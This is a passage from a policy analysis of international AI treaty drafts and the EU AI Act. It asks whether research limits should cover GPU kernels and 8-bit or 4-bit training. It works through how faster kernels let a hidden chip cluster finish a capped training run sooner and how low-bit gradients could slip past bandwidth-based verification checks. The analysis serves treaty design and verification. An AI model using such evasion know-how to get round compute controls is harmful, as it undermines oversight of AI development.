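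The same gap appears in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, an earlier report that Scher wrote with Lisa Thiergart. They attribute the yearly fall in hardware needs to price-performance, which improves about 1.3× a year, and algorithmic efficiency, which improves about 3×. In the cost identity, price-performance is P ÷ p and algorithmic efficiency corresponds to a fall in F. Neither includes utilisation, so neither covers a kernel that gets more operations out of the same chip. A reader could count the kernel under operations per dollar, but the 1.3× figure would still omit it because that figure describes hardware.

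The report considers how well chips run only when it discusses distributed training. Scher and Thiergart discuss splitting a run among 20 data centres and suppose, for illustration, that this costs 30% more. If all the extra cost is chip time, each chip does about 77% as much training per hour as before. They argue that a state could easily afford this, but they don't consider the opposite case, in which better software lets each chip do more per hour.

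That case matters for compute accounting, one of their proposed checks. A data centre's owner declares what its chips have been doing, inspectors verify the declarations, and the owner then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited run. Suppose 400,000 H100-hours remain unexplained and the cap is 10²⁴ operations. At 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per chip-hour, the rate of Karpathy's GPT-2 run, the chips could do 5.6 × 10²³ operations in that time, which is under the cap, but at the rate MIRI's draft assumes for 8-bit training they could do 1.4 × 10²⁴, which is over it. So inspectors have to assume the best software the owner might secretly have.

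### Revising a threshold in operations

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act distinguishes algorithms from hardware, as the verification report does. It requires the European Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary in light of developments "such as algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency". MIRI's 2026 *Summary* of its agreement also lists algorithms and hardware as the two things that make it easier to train a dangerous AI.

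The two developments are reasons to move a threshold in operations in opposite directions. When algorithms improve in the operations sense, models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations become as capable as those the law was meant to cover, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware doesn't change the capability of a 10²⁵ model but lets more developers afford one, which is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to identify models near the state of the art. Faster kernels and shorter number formats have the same effect as better hardware. The Act doesn't name them, but the words "such as" let the Commission consider them. Article 51 doesn't restrict research, so how they are classified would affect only the timing of the Commission's updates to the threshold.

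MIRI's draft would base revisions of its limits on tests. Under Article XIII, the technical body could evaluate models trained within the limits, partly to learn what capability a given number of operations now yields. This directly measures progress in the operations sense, so it is a good basis for changing the caps on training. The same reviews would also inform the limit on unmonitored clusters, but the tests are not enough for that. A year of better kernels would shorten the time 16 H100s need to perform a given number of operations, while leaving capability per operation unchanged. The technical body could detect this by comparing the running times of monitored runs, but the draft doesn't ask it to.

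The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines efficiency as using less compute for the same performance. This definition has the operations sense if "compute" means the number of operations, and the cost sense if it means chips and their time. MIRI's "computational resources" is ambiguous in the same way.

### Kernels and 8-bit training under each text

The table gives the most natural reading of each provision. For caps, it shows whether the change alters how much of the allowance a given model uses.

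| Text | Sense | Better kernels | 8-bit training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti, definition of "algorithmic improvement" | cost | covered, but no obligation follows | covered, but no obligation follows |
| Miotti, cap on training | operations, 32-bit | no effect | depends on the conversion to 32-bit |
| Book treaty, Article VIII | cost | covered for training, doubtful for running a finished model | covered, with the chip's circuits under a separate clause |
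| Scher and colleagues, cap on training | operations | no effect | no effect |
| Scher and colleagues, Article VIII | unclear | covered only if the saving is dramatic or undermines verification | the same |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | operations, with hardware price-performance separate | in neither term | in neither term, unless the hardware figure follows 8-bit peaks |
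| EU AI Act, Article 51(2) | operations | no effect | no effect |
| EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | open-ended | possible reason to revise the threshold | possible reason to revise the threshold |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | depends on the meaning of "compute" | counts only if "compute" means chip time | counts only if "compute" means chip time |

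## Whether a restriction on research should cover kernels and number formats

Anyone drafting a restriction on AI research has to decide whether it covers people who write kernels or work out how to train with fewer bits. Published proposals mostly leave this open. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose their ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some limits on research, but doesn't define their scope. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 ways to check compliance with such limits and deliberately doesn't address what they should cover. Most premises of the arguments below are published, but applying them to kernels is our own inference, except where we name someone who does so.

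### The argument for exempting kernels

The argument from the operations sense has three premises:

1. The cap on training limits the number of operations in a run.
2. Limits on research exist to stop AI from becoming more capable within that cap.
3. A faster kernel does not change how capable a model a given number of operations produces.

If all three are true, kernel research can't weaken the cap, and drafters can leave that research unrestricted. The same holds for research on shorter number formats, as long as the cap counts an 8-bit operation as a full operation.

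MIRI's description of its caps supports this. It calls them a gamble that 10²⁴ operations are too few to train superintelligence with the algorithms and data that existed before the agreement, and that 10²² are too few even with methods developed illegally afterwards. A faster kernel makes neither gamble riskier. Scher and colleagues likewise justify research limits by saying that capability grows with both more operations and better algorithms, so limiting only one still allows growth through the other. However, they do not exempt kernels.

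The first premise is true of a company whose chips inspectors watch. But the draft also limits the chips in small unmonitored clusters, and a secret cluster is limited only by the risk of discovery. Suppose a state hides 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, they finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. Kernels that raise utilisation to 60% cut this to 20 days, and an 8-bit recipe that is 1.3 times faster again cuts it to 15, which gives other governments about half as long to notice.

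Instead of restricting research, drafters could set the chip limit by assuming the best software anyone could ever write. An H100 in 8-bit arithmetic cannot exceed 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so eight of them need at least two years to reach 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues wanted the same margin from 16 chips at 50% utilisation, so halving their limit would cover every possible kernel gain on that chip. They already mention 8 H100-equivalents as a fallback. But a lower limit would make the search for hardware harder, and they already expect clusters below about 100 chips to be hard to find and consider even the 16-chip limit challenging to enforce.

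The second premise leaves out half of the draft's purpose, because the research limits also protect verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a check that restricts the data flowing in and out of a group of chips, so that they can run a finished model but can't efficiently join a larger training run. Chips that train together have to exchange gradients, and a format that sends each gradient in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts that traffic to a quarter. If inspectors set the limit for 16-bit gradients, it would be four times too high for 4-bit ones. Neither an operation count nor a price would reveal this danger. The draft's clause on distributed training probably covers it already, so drafters could still exempt formats that only speed up arithmetic.

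The same three premises would also exempt chip design, because a faster chip doesn't change what an operation achieves. But both the MIRI draft and the treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* restrict chip design. Scher and colleagues restrict it partly because a data centre with more efficient chips uses less electricity for the same performance and is easier to conceal. A kernel that lets 700 chips do the work of 1,000 also makes a data centre easier to conceal. Anyone who wants to restrict chip design but exempt kernels needs another difference between them, and the only good candidate is the size of the possible gains.

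#### Cheaper experiments

A faster kernel may also raise capability within the cap indirectly. It lets researchers test more ideas on the same chips, and one of those ideas may be a method that needs fewer operations.

How much this matters depends on whether computing power limits the researcher. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) found that capping developers at 8 H100s, or at the number of operations used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations it catalogued. Scher puts the median innovation at around 10²¹ operations, which eight H100s deliver in 3.7 days at 40% utilisation and 2.4 days at 60%. The better kernel saves a little over a day there, which is probably much less than the time it took to think of the idea.

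Scher points out that many ideas succeed in small tests and fail at scale, so researchers who want to advance the frontier need bigger tests, which are easier to detect. Better kernels would let a hidden cluster run a bigger test without adding chips. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much compute limits this kind of research.

Scher also informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut research effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. Even if progress rose in full proportion to the number of experiments, a 1.5-fold kernel gain would raise the 10% only to 15%, so the ban on other research would still cause nearly all of the slowdown.

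Scher expects that if AI systems take over the research, it will need compute but no longer need human experts. A kernel that runs models 1.5 times as fast would give a secret project 1.5 times as many automated researchers on the same chips, and a cap on training wouldn't limit them. *The Closing Window* suggests a partial answer. If dangerous amounts of this work need a lot of compute, only large clusters could supply it, and inspectors would already be watching them. Scher is less reassured, because running a model takes relatively few chips.

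#### Kernels that make new models trainable

The third premise assumes that the old software could have trained the same model, only more slowly. FlashAttention's result on Path-X, a benchmark with very long sequences, is a counterexample, because no earlier transformer had done better than chance on it.

A defender of the exemption can answer that the kernel is harmless until someone uses it in a new model design, which the research limits already cover. That answer works when the kernel enables an unfamiliar architecture, but not when it allows longer passages, because passage length is a setting that a developer can change without doing any research. The restriction would have to list passage length among the things inspectors check.

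### The argument for covering kernels

The argument from the cost sense also has three premises:

1. Money and chips determine what a developer can train.
2. Anything that lowers the cost of training puts more capable models within reach.
3. Better kernels and shorter number formats lower that cost.

So a restriction on kernels is as justified as one on model designs. Sanderson and colleagues come closest to this view in print. They name FlashAttention among the innovations that help even developers with very little compute, and conclude that controls on hardware can't stop all progress. But they ask for oversight that understands, anticipates and "potentially" guides algorithmic research, which is much weaker than a ban. The book treaty's clause on "efficiency" goes further than their proposal. Their measure of compute savings also attributes no savings to FlashAttention.

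Whether the first premise is true depends on the developer. Scher describes three kinds of actor who might break the rules, and different things limit each of them. The second and third columns are our own analysis:

| Who might break the rules | What limits them | What a better kernel gives them |
|---|---|---|
| A state with secret data centres | the number of chips it can hide | more operations before anyone finds out |
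| A known AI company on monitored chips | the cap on operations | a cheaper run of the same size |
| A rogue academic or small group | money and a handful of chips | larger or more frequent experiments |

Kernels therefore matter for the first and third actors and hardly for the second. Scher expects the third to progress slowly, if at all, except through a new paradigm, so most of the case for covering kernels rests on secret state projects. Such a state can afford the electricity, so the relevant constraint is chip time.

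The most obvious objection to the cost sense is that it covers far too much, including cheaper power contracts, better cooling and lower interest rates on loans for chips. The fixed-hardware version excludes all of these. Cluster scheduling, which decides which jobs run on which chips and when, is harder to exclude because better scheduling leaves fewer chips idle and so reduces a project's chip time. A drafter could exclude it by measuring the chip time of a single run on chips already assigned to it.

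Even then, the restriction would still overreach to some extent. Programs outside AI also multiply matrices, and under the MIRI draft companies may keep serving existing models. A kernel for matrix multiplication or attention speeds up both a permitted chatbot and a prohibited training run. Scher and colleagues hope that their restrictions will do negligible damage outside AI, even if they are somewhat broad within it. A rule that covered general matrix kernels would make that harder to achieve. Restricting only kernels written for AI training would do less damage, but a secret project could still use the general ones.

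#### How far the gains can go

The gains from better kernels and number formats are bounded, as Byrnes noted, because utilisation can't exceed 100% and a number needs at least one bit. This weakens the case for restricting research on them. A developer at 40% utilisation can gain at most a factor of 2.5 from better kernels. Moving from 16 to 8 bits gains at most another factor of 2 on an H100, for a combined factor of 5. At the 3× a year that Scher and colleagues assume for algorithms, a factor of 5 equals about a year and a half of progress.

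Going from 16 bits to one, with speed rising in proportion, would add a factor of 16 instead of 2. Together with perfect utilisation, the total gain would be a factor of 40, or about three years and four months of progress at the same rate. This assumes that one-bit training loses nothing, so the real ceiling is probably far lower. An agreement meant to last for decades can allow for a one-time gain of this size by setting its other limits tighter at the start. It can't do that for algorithms, because nobody knows where their gains stop.

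Defenders of the cost sense can fairly reply that a single factor can matter a great deal if the margins are thin. The hidden cluster above went from 29 days to 15 without any new chips. The ceiling on these gains has also moved in the past, because each new chip lowered utilisation and gave engineers fresh gains to recover. But both treaty drafts restrict research on faster chips. If those clauses worked, the ceiling would stay roughly where it is, so the objection that the gains are limited would be stronger under a treaty than it is today.

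#### Whether inspectors could enforce it

A programmer can write a kernel and time it on one GPU without training anything. Scher regards even clusters of about 8 H100s as effectively undetectable, so a ban on kernel work would be harder to check than a ban on new model designs.

Inspectors could read the kernels that monitored data centres use, but the cap on operations already limits the models trained there. Better kernels help most on hidden chips, where inspectors can't read the code. A ban might still help by keeping new kernels from being published, since a secret project could otherwise use them. The project would then have to write its own, which a state with good engineers could probably do.

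### Positions between the two

Drafters don't have to choose one sense for the whole agreement. Three imaginary projects show how the alternatives differ:

- A new attention kernel runs attention twice as fast and gives the same results apart from rounding. If attention takes a fifth of the running time, the whole run takes 10% less time.
- An 8-bit training recipe reaches the same loss as 16-bit training with the same number of tokens, 1.3 times as fast.
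- A new optimiser needs a third fewer tokens to reach the same loss, and each token takes the same number of operations and the same time. It gives a gain of 1.5 in both senses.

Our classification under each rule is:

| Rule | Attention kernel | 8-bit recipe | Optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations sense | unrestricted | unrestricted | restricted |
| Cost sense | restricted | restricted | restricted |
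| Two definitions with separate rules | monitored | monitored | banned |
| Test by effect | unrestricted | probably unrestricted | depends on the bar |
| Test by purpose | unrestricted if its purpose is to serve existing models | restricted | restricted |
| List of approved methods | allowed if the list ignores speed | needs its own entry | barred until the list includes it |

#### Two definitions with separate rules

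An agreement could ban research that reduces the operations needed for a given capability and only monitor research that makes the same operations cheaper. This combination is ours, but its parts come from the draft by Scher and colleagues, which divides restricted research into "Banned" and "Controlled" and requires governments to monitor the controlled kind. The agreement would ban the optimiser, while the team with the attention kernel would register its plans and submit its results for review before publication, two of the checks that Scher lists. If the review showed that a kernel or the 8-bit recipe raised the number of operations a chip delivers per hour, the technical body would lower the limit on unmonitored clusters to match.

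Separate rules let each kind of progress change only the limit it threatens, but some projects belong to both kinds. The Apertus team, for example, changed its model's design to suit a number format by reordering the normalisation layers. A FlashAttention-like kernel that makes much longer passages trainable would also need the stricter rule. Officials would have to read each project closely, and researchers would often not know in advance which rule applied.

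#### Tests by effect and by purpose

Scher and colleagues' own article mainly restricts research by its effect, covering work that would materially advance towards superintelligence or undermine verification. It would clearly allow the attention kernel's 10% saving and probably the 8-bit recipe's 1.3-fold speed-up. It might also allow the optimiser's 1.5-fold saving if officials took the draft's word "dramatically" at face value. But small gains add up, and ten successive gains of 10% multiply to 2.6. A developer at 40% utilisation could gain at most 2.5-fold from better kernels, whereas optimisers and model designs have no known ceiling. An effect test therefore needs a running total more for methods that save operations than for kernels.

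Officials would also have to predict effects before the research happens, which Scher calls inherently difficult. It's fairly easy for a kernel, because a short timing test measures the speed-up and the loss doesn't change. Predictions are least reliable for research like the optimiser, which matters most, because its benefit at scale might be larger or smaller than in a small test, and only a large run would show which. The MIRI draft allows for mistakes. Governments would set up secure channels for reporting accidental discoveries, and the head of the technical body could widen the restrictions immediately for thirty days when waiting would be a security risk.

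A test based on purpose requires no prediction, but developers can choose which purpose to declare. The draft contains one narrow test of this kind, for training methods "specifically optimized" to evade the caps. A purpose test would distinguish training from running a model much better than it would distinguish dangerous training from harmless training. A company could truthfully say that it wrote the attention kernel to serve its existing chatbot. Officials could check whether the kernel also computes the backward pass, which only training needs, and treat a kernel without one as harmless. The 8-bit recipe and the optimiser have no use outside training, so a purpose test would cover both. It would cover them even if the developer were training a medical image classifier, unless the agreement exempted that work separately.

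#### A list of methods

MIRI's draft already has a list of approved techniques for its monitored training runs. Any method that a drafter leaves out, such as a kernel, is illegal under an approved list but legal under a list of forbidden methods. The United States used a forbidden list for cryptography, which it kept on its Munitions List until 1996, as Scher and colleagues note.

An approved list could treat kernels sensibly if it described what a program computes instead of how. Any kernel that produced the same results as a listed step, apart from rounding, would pass without a new entry. Scher suggests that an AI system could screen code and report only whether it contains a novel training algorithm, which would suit this approach and protect trade secrets. The 8-bit recipe would need its own entry, because it rounds much more coarsely and may need changes elsewhere to keep the loss down.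 The technical body could approve it after checking that it doesn't beat 16-bit training at the same number of operations. The optimiser would stay off the list because it would produce different parameters from any listed one.

Like any check on monitored chips, the list cannot be enforced in a secret data centre. Scher values the review of training code mainly because it stops a secret project from using a large monitored cluster to scale up methods it discovered on a small hidden one. This matters for the optimiser, which would make the monitored model more capable, but hardly at all for the kernel, which would only make a permitted run cheaper.
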